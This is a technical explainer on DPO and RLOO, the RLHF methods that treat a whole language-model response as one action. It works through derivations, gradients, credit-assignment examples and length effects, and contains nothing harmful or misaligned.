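# DPO and RLOO: aligning language models by treating a whole response as one action

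## Two ways to describe a model writing a response

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) are methods for training a language model from judgements of its complete responses. They belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of techniques for turning a model that only continues text into one that answers questions in a way people like. A model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, until it produces a special token that marks the end. A response of a few paragraphs therefore involves several hundred choices. DPO and RLOO treat all of these as one choice, judged as a whole. Researchers disagree about how harmful this simplification is.

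Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic RLHF pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people will like. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Lambert contrasts the first step, which updates the model token by token, with RLHF, which tunes it at the level of the response. This contrast fairly describes what the feedback applies to, but both kinds of training change the model's token probabilities.

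### From token probabilities to response probabilities

Given a prompt and some text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is a response of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it:

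$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2}) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}).$$

The probability of a response is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to extend REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, to language models. A training method can only raise the probability of a whole response by raising the probabilities of at least some of its tokens. The method can therefore treat the response as one action while the model still writes it token by token.

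### The token-level view and the bandit view

The token-level view describes a response as the model writes it, one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice leads to a new situation, or state. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added to the end.

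The bandit view considers only the prompt and the complete response. It is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", where a gambler pulls an arm, sees a payout, and the round is over. For a language model, the prompt is the only state and each possible response is an arm.

| | Token-level view | Bandit view |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The whole response |
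| Transition | Append the token to the text | None: the episode ends |
| Reward | A score when the end token appears, none before | A score for the response |
| Decisions per prompt | As many as there are tokens | One |

Some papers call the bandit view "single-step". A step here is a decision in the reinforcement-learning sense, not a step of reasoning within the response. Writing a forty-line proof is still a single-step problem in this view, because the model receives one prompt and the trainer records the whole proof as one action.

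### Why the two views agree for a single response

Two features of text generation make the descriptions interchangeable. Appending a token is deterministic: the same text plus the same token always yields the same new text, so the only randomness lies in the model's own sampling. And the score depends on the finished text alone. Picking tokens one after another until the end token appears is then the same lottery as drawing one complete response from the list of all possible responses, with the product above as its probability. The expected reward is

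$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\Big]$$

in either view, and so the same policy is best in both. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, the paper that made the case for RLOO in RLHF, draw on this when they reduce the token-level process to one with just an initial state (the prompt) and a terminal state (the finished text).

Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, extends the argument to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. Cai unrolls the token-level expression one token at a time and arrives back at the bandit expression. The derivation sets the discount factor to 1 and evaluates every token by the result of the full completion. This second condition holds on average, but it leaves out any information about individual tokens. Cai also prefers the bandit description because trainers draw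 prompts independently from a fixed dataset. A response therefore has no influence on which prompt comes next, unlike the actions in ordinary reinforcement learning, which steer an agent into better or worse situations.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A robot may have good reason to prefer a reward now to one in an hour, but a correct answer isn't worth less because it took more tokens to write. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set $\gamma$ to 1 because the score applies to the whole text rather than to individual tokens.

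This holds for one response to one prompt. When a user, a tool or another environment replies partway through, the model's tokens no longer determine what text comes next, and the model cannot choose the whole exchange as a single action.

Even for one response, the two descriptions agree only on the goal and the average direction of training. Actual training uses a few sampled responses instead of that average, and two methods with the same goal can extract very different amounts of information from the same sample.

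### Where the score comes from

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can score a response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A program can't check a polite refusal or a news summary this way, and people are not very consistent at assigning absolute scores. RLHF therefore relies mostly on preference pairs, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

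To turn such choices into numbers, researchers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring response $y^w$ to response $y^l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y^w)}}{e^{r(x, y^w)} + e^{r(x, y^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big).$$

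Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance if the gap is 1, and about 88% if it is 2. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. Developers train the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l))$ over a dataset of pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other.

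The model of annotator preferences works whether a response is treated as one action or as a sequence of tokens. In the token-level version, which Rafailov and colleagues write out, the score of a response is the sum of the rewards for its tokens, and the annotator's choice depends on the two responses' sums. A preference therefore constrains only the totals, and infinitely many ways of dividing them among tokens fit the choice equally well. For example, an annotator who prefers one summary to another has not indicated whether its opening, its accuracy or its last sentence led to the choice.

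A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint drifts into odd text; Ahmadian and colleagues note that optimisation without a penalty makes the model's writing less coherent. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The objective becomes

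$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x, y) \big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, reports a $\beta$ of 0.05 for most of its runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. RLOO optimizes this objective directly, using sampled responses. DPO starts from the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model.

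The penalty complicates the earlier statement that only the finished text receives a score. For a sampled response, the penalty is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and since the logarithm of a product is a sum, it splits exactly into one term per token. In the token-level set-up of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, every token receives its own penalty term, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. A bandit method subtracts the sum of these terms from the score, so the total reward is the same in both descriptions.

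### Policy gradients, baselines and advantages

RLOO and its older rivals improve the policy by policy gradient: sample a response, see how well it did, and shift the parameters so that its tokens become more probable if it did well and less probable if it did badly. Lambert writes the general form as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

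The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The weight $\Psi_t$ determines how far to move along that direction, and whether to move forwards or backwards. Algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they choose $\Psi_t$.

Plain REINFORCE weights every token by the total reward $R$. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. If all rewards lie between 8 and 10, training pushes every sampled response to become more likely, including the poor ones, and the policy improves only because the push is slightly stronger for the good ones. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward fixes most of this. With $b = 9$, a response that scores 8 has weight $-1$ and becomes less likely. The subtraction does not bias the gradient as long as $b$ does not depend on the token being weighted. Cai gives a short proof that the baseline's contribution,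 averaged over all the tokens the model might have chosen, is $b \sum \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, because the probabilities add up to 1. RLOO builds its baseline from the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The best-known baselines use the value of a state, $V(s_t)$, which is the expected final reward if the current policy carries on writing from that point. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a partial solution is just the chance that the model will finish it correctly. The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average action from the same state. Since appending a token is deterministic, this works out as

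$$A(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is whatever reward arrives at that token, usually none. Until the last token, then, the advantage of a token is the change it makes to the chance of success. A partial response has a value even though nobody scores it, and this is the crux of the dispute over the bandit view. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary when only full ones earn rewards. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, take the opposite side, at least for reasoning tasks, and hold that knowing which partial responses were promising should improve training.

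Researchers usually compare DPO and RLOO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard token-level method. PPO keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network. The value network is typically a language model whose output layer produces a single number. PPO trains it alongside the policy, using squared error, to predict the final reward from every partial response. Generalised advantage estimation then turns these predictions into a separate advantage for each token, using a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the immediate change in predicted value, which has little noise but inherits every error in the network's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the actual final reward minus the value predicted just before the token, which is noisier but depends less on the network. Lambert gives 0.95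 as a common default. PPO also takes several update steps on each batch of responses. It clips the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping means that a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction.

In practice, papers have always mixed the two views. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes its set-up as a "bandit environment" and then trains with PPO, using a per-token penalty and a value function that starts as a copy of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in fitting the reward as a bandit problem and optimising it per token. It may be better to call this a mixture of vocabularies, because the two objectives coincide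 for a single response. Later work switches between the views openly. For example, the pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) comes with a note that it moves freely between them.

### Credit assignment: a worked example

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response caused its good or bad result. Suppose a small model has to find the price of three shirts at $20 each after a 10% discount. It writes a solution in three steps:

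1. Three shirts cost $60.
2. Ten per cent of $60 is $0.60.
3. The total is $59.40.

The right answer is $54, so the reward is 0. Suppose the model solves this problem half the time. Its chance of success is 0.5 at the prompt and still 0.5 after the first step, which is correct and routine. The error in step 2 cuts the chance to 0.1 rather than 0, because the model sometimes goes back and corrects such an error. After step 3, the chance is 0.

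| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Step-level advantage | Weight in the bandit view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The step-level advantages are most negative at the slip and slightly negative at step 3, where the subtraction is fine but the model missed its last chance to catch the error. They add up to −0.5, the reward of 0 minus the 0.5 expected at the prompt. A bandit method computes the same −0.5 but applies it in full to every token. Training on this response therefore makes the model less likely to write that three shirts cost $60.

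Over many samples, this does less harm than it seems to. Half of the responses that begin with the correct first step succeed and get a weight of +0.5, and the other half get −0.5, so the effect on step 1 averages to zero. Responses that contain the slip succeed one time in ten, so their average weight is −0.4. Both averages equal the step-level advantages. Step 3 gets −0.5 instead of −0.1, but the extra −0.4 applies to every possible continuation from the slip, so it acts as a baseline and cancels. The bandit view is simpler but noisier, because the negative weight step 1 gets in one sample is only offset by other samples.

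PPO reproduces the step-level column if it has a perfect value network and $\lambda = 0$. With the same network and $\lambda = 1$, the three weights become −0.5, −0.5 and −0.1, so everything up to and including the slip gets the same weight as in the bandit view, and only the text after it gets a smaller penalty. The common setting of 0.95 lies in between, and because the discounting happens per token, a change in predicted value has less effect on tokens further back. If the predicted value falls by 0.4 at one token, this lowers the weight of a token 20 places earlier by about 0.14 and has almost no effect on a token 100 places earlier. How well PPO assigns credit depends on this setting and, more importantly, on how good the value network's predictions are.

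Chances like those in the table can't be observed directly, so Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate them by feeding a partial solution back to the model, letting it finish several times and counting the successes. This is possible because the state is only text. On a sample of competition mathematics problems, they found that most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. Their example is the reverse of the shirts example, with one step supplying the key insight, after which the model always succeeds. If that pattern is typical, a uniform weight applies mostly to tokens that made little or no difference.

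Longer responses make the mismatch worse. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts the responses of early RLHF at around 500 tokens and those of reasoning models on hard competition problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Zhang calls the uniform weight a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses. RLOO makes this approximation, as does group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a close relative that also compares responses to the same prompt.

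### The bandit view in machine translation

The bandit view of text generation is older than chat models. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a translation system without correct translations, using only a score for the one translation it proposed for each sentence. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended the idea to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. They sampled a full translation, obtained one score for it, and weighted the gradient of the translation's log-probability by that score, with an average of past rewards as a baseline. They also tried learning from comparisons between two translations. Adapting a French-to-English system to new kinds of text in this way gained up to 5.89 points of BLEU, a standard measure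 of overlap with reference translations. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between this work and RLHF.

In both of those papers, however, the "users" were simulations that computed BLEU against a hidden reference. Learning from real people proved harder. An early deployment in online retail collected 148,000 five-star ratings of translated product titles, but training on them failed. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the ratings were unreliable, so they recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations more carefully. They fitted one reward model to five-point ratings and another, a Bradley–Terry model, to pairwise preferences. Training against the first improved translation by more than 1 BLEU point, and the five-point ratings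 were easier to learn from than the preferences.

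## How DPO learns from a preference between two whole responses

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on preference pairs, without first fitting a separate reward model. Its loss has almost the same form as the loss for a reward model, since both penalise a network for scoring the rejected response above the preferred one. In DPO, however, the score comes from the language model's own probabilities, so fitting the score also trains the language model.

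### Deriving the loss

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose for now that the trainer knows the reward $r(x, y)$ of every possible response. The KL-penalised objective for that prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big].$$

The distribution over responses that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

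The partition function $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy generates the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

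To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

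This solution is older than DPO, and it isn't much use on its own because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing $Z(x)$ by noticing that the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This gives the probability of the annotator's choice in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model.

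The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and to pick the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y^w,\, y^l)}\big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x, y^w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y^l) \big) \big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big].$$

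The difference of logarithms in the second formula is called the log-ratio of a response. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x, y)$, and the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair is called the margin. The DPO paper also proves that implicit rewards can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can describe. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward function differs from exactly one implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

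All of this describes the exact optimum. It assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the trainer has enough comparisons to determine the rewards. Real datasets don't fully meet either condition.

### Where the derivation treats the response as one action

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues describe the original DPO derivation as a bandit problem in which the whole response is a single arm. This view matters for the formula for $\pi^*$, which ties the probability of a response to the reward of that same response. A single token's probability reflects expected future reward as well as any reward of its own, because the optimal policy picks a token partly for what can follow it.

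The bandit view also makes it simpler to cancel $Z(x)$. The prompt is the only state, so there is one normalising constant per prompt, and both responses share it. If each token is an action instead, each partial text has its own constant, and the two responses pass through different partial texts. A later token-level derivation handles these constants and reaches the same loss, so the bandit view is convenient for deriving DPO but not necessary.

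The loss function in the DPO paper's code treats each response as one action. It takes one log-probability per response from the policy and one from the reference model. These are already summed over tokens, so the function receives four totals for each pair of responses and no information about individual tokens.

### The gradient, token by token

Individual tokens come back when the trainer differentiates the loss, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Write $m$ for the margin. For one pair, the gradient is

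$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \sigma(-m) \Big[ \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t}) \Big].$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so it pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one. The same coefficient, $\beta\, \sigma(-m)$, scales the push on every token.

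Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. Partway through training, the log-ratio of the preferred response is +2, so the policy is about 7 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The log-ratio of the rejected response is −3, so the policy is about 20 times less likely to write that one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$, and the coefficient is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.038$. Every token in the pair gets this coefficient, positive in the preferred response and negative in the rejected one. The coefficient is the same whether the +2 came from one token that became much more probable or from 200 tokens whose log-probabilities each rose by 0.01.

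| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Coefficient on every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

The first row is the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are still identical. The coefficient rises towards $\beta$ if the model ranks the pair wrongly and falls towards zero once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. So DPO does weight its data unevenly, but with one coefficient for each pair. Rafailov and colleagues thought this weighting important because a simpler baseline without it failed. The baseline just raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other, and some of its summaries of Reddit posts were mostly the word "when", repeated until the output ended.

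The same coefficient can affect tokens by different amounts, as Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own raw score is $1 - p$. With the coefficient from the example, the gradient on that score has size about 0.0004 for a token at probability 0.99 and about 0.034 for a token at 0.1. DPO therefore acts mostly on tokens the model was unsure about. Some of these tokens will have decided the annotator's preference, but many will be arbitrary choices of wording.

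A DPO update can also move a response's probability in the wrong direction. Both responses' probabilities depend on the same parameters, so an update meant to lower the rejected response's probability can lower the preferred one's too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small DPO step always widens the gap between the two log-probabilities, but that both can still rise or both can fall.

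### Shared openings cancel

The DPO gradient separates tokens by their role in only one part of a response, the opening words it shares with the other response. Each token in this opening appears in the gradient once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, after the same preceding text, so the two terms cancel. Learning from a pair therefore begins at the first token where the responses differ, as *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows.

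The problem about three $20 shirts with a 10% discount shows the effect. Suppose the preferred solution reads "Three shirts cost $60. Ten per cent of $60 is $6. The total is $54." The rejected one makes the familiar mistake, "Ten per cent of $60 is $0.60", and ends with $59.40. The correct statement that three shirts cost $60 has a weight of exactly zero in this pair, whereas training on the failed solution alone would make it less likely. The first token with any weight is at the mistake, where one solution begins the number 6 and the other begins 0.60.

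After that point, DPO does not localise the error any further. The subtraction in the rejected solution is correct given the wrong discount, but its tokens receive the same coefficient as the slip. In the previous section's step-by-step accounting, the slip lowered the model's chance of success by four times as much as the final line did, a distinction DPO does not make. The words "The total is" occur in both solutions but follow different text, so their terms are similar but not identical and cancel only approximately.

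It follows that where two responses first differ matters more than how many tokens differ. If two forty-line proofs are identical up to the last line, nearly every token's contribution cancels, and the comparison is almost a label for that line. If they differ only in one symbol on the first line, almost nothing cancels exactly. Fodeh and colleagues encountered this problem when training models to extract structured records from text. A correct and an incorrect record may differ in a single label, followed by many identical brackets and field names. In their two datasets, the tokens that determined correctness made up only about 20% and 13% of a record. They measured the gradient and found that, in DPO and similar methods, a substantial share of an update can go to formatting, a problem they call gradient dilution.

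Researchers can localise the training signal by constructing pairs whose responses share an opening. Step-DPO, for example, which *GAW-PO* (2026) describes, contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct partial solution. The shared opening cancels out, however, so if the model is unsure of a correct token there, the pair doesn't directly help it learn that token, as Fodeh and colleagues note. The opening's probability can still change, because updates for later tokens alter the shared parameters.

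### Pairs that differ throughout

Pairs in ordinary preference data rarely share a long opening. Two separately sampled answers to a request for advice usually differ within a few words, and DPO applies the full coefficient to every token after that point. Even if the preference rests on one wrong fact in the third paragraph, the greeting and the commas get the same coefficient as the tokens that state that fact.

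Saini and colleagues found that 69 token types account for 55% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant responses. Such frequent tokens are mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, and they appear in both preferred and rejected responses. A ranking model given only the frequent tokens of each response agreed with the human choice 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. It agreed 67.8% of the time when given the complete responses and 61.4% when the frequent tokens were removed. Isolated function words are strange input for any ranking model, so the 51.7% figure probably overstates how uninformative these tokens are in context. Still, a large share of the terms in a typical DPO gradient seems to have little to do with why the annotator preferred one response.

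Over a whole dataset these terms do less damage, because DPO pushes a comma's probability up in one pair and down in the next, while it pushes tokens that tend to occur in better responses up more often than down. This averaging requires more pairs.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the equal coefficient for a different reason. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they argue that early tokens should get more weight. They took 1,000 preference pairs, cut both responses off at various points, and had a model finish each fragment several times. Completions of the preferred fragments scored higher even when the fragments were very short, and the gap grew more and more slowly as the fragments got longer. A few opening words can commit a model to a refusal or a wrong approach, but they account for only a few terms in a sum that may have hundreds.

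DPO changes early tokens the most, even though it gives every token in a response the same coefficient. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO model with its reference model position by position and found that they diverged most at the start of the response and much less later. The paper interprets this as a sign that the preference signal is mainly in the opening. A more mechanical explanation may also be true. A given coefficient has the most effect on tokens the model is uncertain about, and Xiao and colleagues report that models are least certain about their first tokens.

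### A fixed set of pairs

In its original form, DPO is an offline method: the trainer collects all the pairs beforehand, and the model generates no responses during training. Ideally, the responses come from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did this for film reviews, sampling four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and forming all six pairs from each set. For dialogue, they used 170,000 existing conversations with responses from an unknown model. To reduce the mismatch between those responses and the reference model, they first trained their own model to imitate the preferred responses and used the result as the reference.

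The algebra holds no matter who wrote the responses, as long as both answer the same prompt. With enough comparisons covering every kind of response, the fit would be right everywhere. A finite dataset constrains the policy only on the responses it contains and, by generalisation, on similar ones. When training makes a rejected response less likely, other responses must become more likely, and these may be of a kind that appears in no pair. The loss would not measure this. A method that samples from the current policy would eventually produce such a response, score it and apply the KL penalty to it. In DPO, $\beta$ affects training only through the responses in the dataset.

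This weakness has a separate cause from the effects of treating a response as one action. The same loss works on fresh pairs, so a trainer can sample new responses from the current policy, have people or a reward model compare them, and continue training. For some of the models in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. They did this only once, before training, so the pairs matched the policy at the start and gradually went out of date. Offline DPO therefore differs from a method that samples as it trains in at least two ways, the source of its responses and its treatment of tokens, and the treatment of tokens may not be the more important one.

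### How the sum brings in length

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times a sum of log-ratios, one per token, so longer responses have more terms. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the sum rises by 1 for a 100-token response and by 3 for a 300-token response. When the preferred response is longer, many tiny changes can therefore produce a large margin even if the model has learned little about quality. If the 300-token response is preferred, the gradient has 300 terms that raise token log-probabilities and 100 that lower them, all with the same coefficient.

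The reference model removes part of the problem. A raw log-probability falls with every added token, but it falls for the reference model too, and the log-ratio is zero at the start of training for a response of any length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the length of a response and the trained model's average log-probability per token. It was 0.82 after training on plain sums without a reference model, and 0.59 after DPO. However, their DPO models did not write longer responses than the models they trained with explicit length normalisation, so this correlation is a poor predictor of how verbose a model will be.

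Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a theoretical account of why DPO models become wordy, but their argument doesn't explain it. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the derivative is inversely proportional to that probability. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the loss appears far more sensitive to them. But training adjusts the model's parameters, so the chain rule multiplies this derivative by the gradient of the probability, which is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability cancels, leaving the gradient given above, with equal coefficients for both responses. A longer response does still contribute more terms to that gradient.

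The data can also teach a model to favor length, since people and automated judges often prefer longer answers, and a method that fits their preferences will learn this whether it sums or averages. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study the problem in DPO, and linked it to the model moving outside the range of responses in its training data. Their remedy adds a term for the difference in length to the margin, which lowers the coefficient when the preferred response is longer, but all tokens in the pair still share that coefficient. Two other remedies change the weights of tokens according to their position, not their content. Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of the part of the longer response that extends past the length of the shorter one, and Xiao and colleagues cut that part off.

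SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, replaces the sum with an average and drops the reference model. Its implicit reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and its loss also requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. Without the division by length, their models produced long, repetitive text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that the division carries over to the gradient coefficients. A token in a 300-token response therefore gets a third of the weight of a token in a 100-token response, though all tokens within a response still count equally. SimPO also loses some of DPO's localisation, because a shared opening cancels exactly only if both responses have the same length. If the preferred response has 150 tokens and the rejected one 100, the opening they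 share has a net weight of $\frac{1}{150} - \frac{1}{100} = -\frac{1}{300}$ per token. Training then pushes the opening down half as hard as it pushes up the rest of the preferred response.

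## How RLOO learns from the scores of several whole responses

DPO learns from comparisons already in its training data, while RLOO makes its own by having the policy generate several new responses to the same prompt. A reward model or an answer checker scores each response. Training then makes a response more likely if it scored above the average of the others, and less likely if it scored below.

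### REINFORCE with the whole response as the action

Take a single prompt $x$ and let $R(x, y)$ be the total reward for response $y$. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

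The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. Even one response gives an unbiased estimate, meaning it is correct on average. The formula doesn't require differentiating the score, so the score can come from a neural network, a program or a person.

Now subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The baseline may itself be random, as long as it is independent of $y$ once the prompt is fixed. Cai's argument for single tokens carries over to whole responses, and the baseline's average contribution to the gradient is

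$$\mathbb{E}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = \mathbb{E}[b] \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[b]\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[b]\; \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first equality relies on independence, which lets us replace the average of the product with the product of the averages. A baseline that includes the score of $y$ breaks this independence.

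The simplest baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues consider is the average of all rewards seen so far in training. It takes little compute, but it is the same for every prompt. Suppose the model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and the running average is 0.5. A success on an easy problem then has a weight of +0.5, even though success was expected, and a failure on a hard problem has a weight of −0.5. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) gives the general form of the baseline as $b(x)$, which can differ for each prompt. If each prompt's baseline is the model's success rate on it, these weights shrink to +0.1 and −0.1. The average gradient stays the same, but individual estimates of it are much less noisy. Nobody knows the model's success rate on each prompt in advance, so PPO trains a value network to predict it.

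### The other responses as a baseline

*Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) samples several answers to the same input and uses the average score of the other answers as the baseline for each one. The other answers are independent draws, so the proof above applies. The paper tested this on the travelling salesman problem with 20 cities, in which a network lists the cities one at a time and the length of the finished tour is the only score. Training with several samples per problem reached the same performance with less data than training with one. It also saved computation, because the part of the network that processes the problem ran only once for all the samples.

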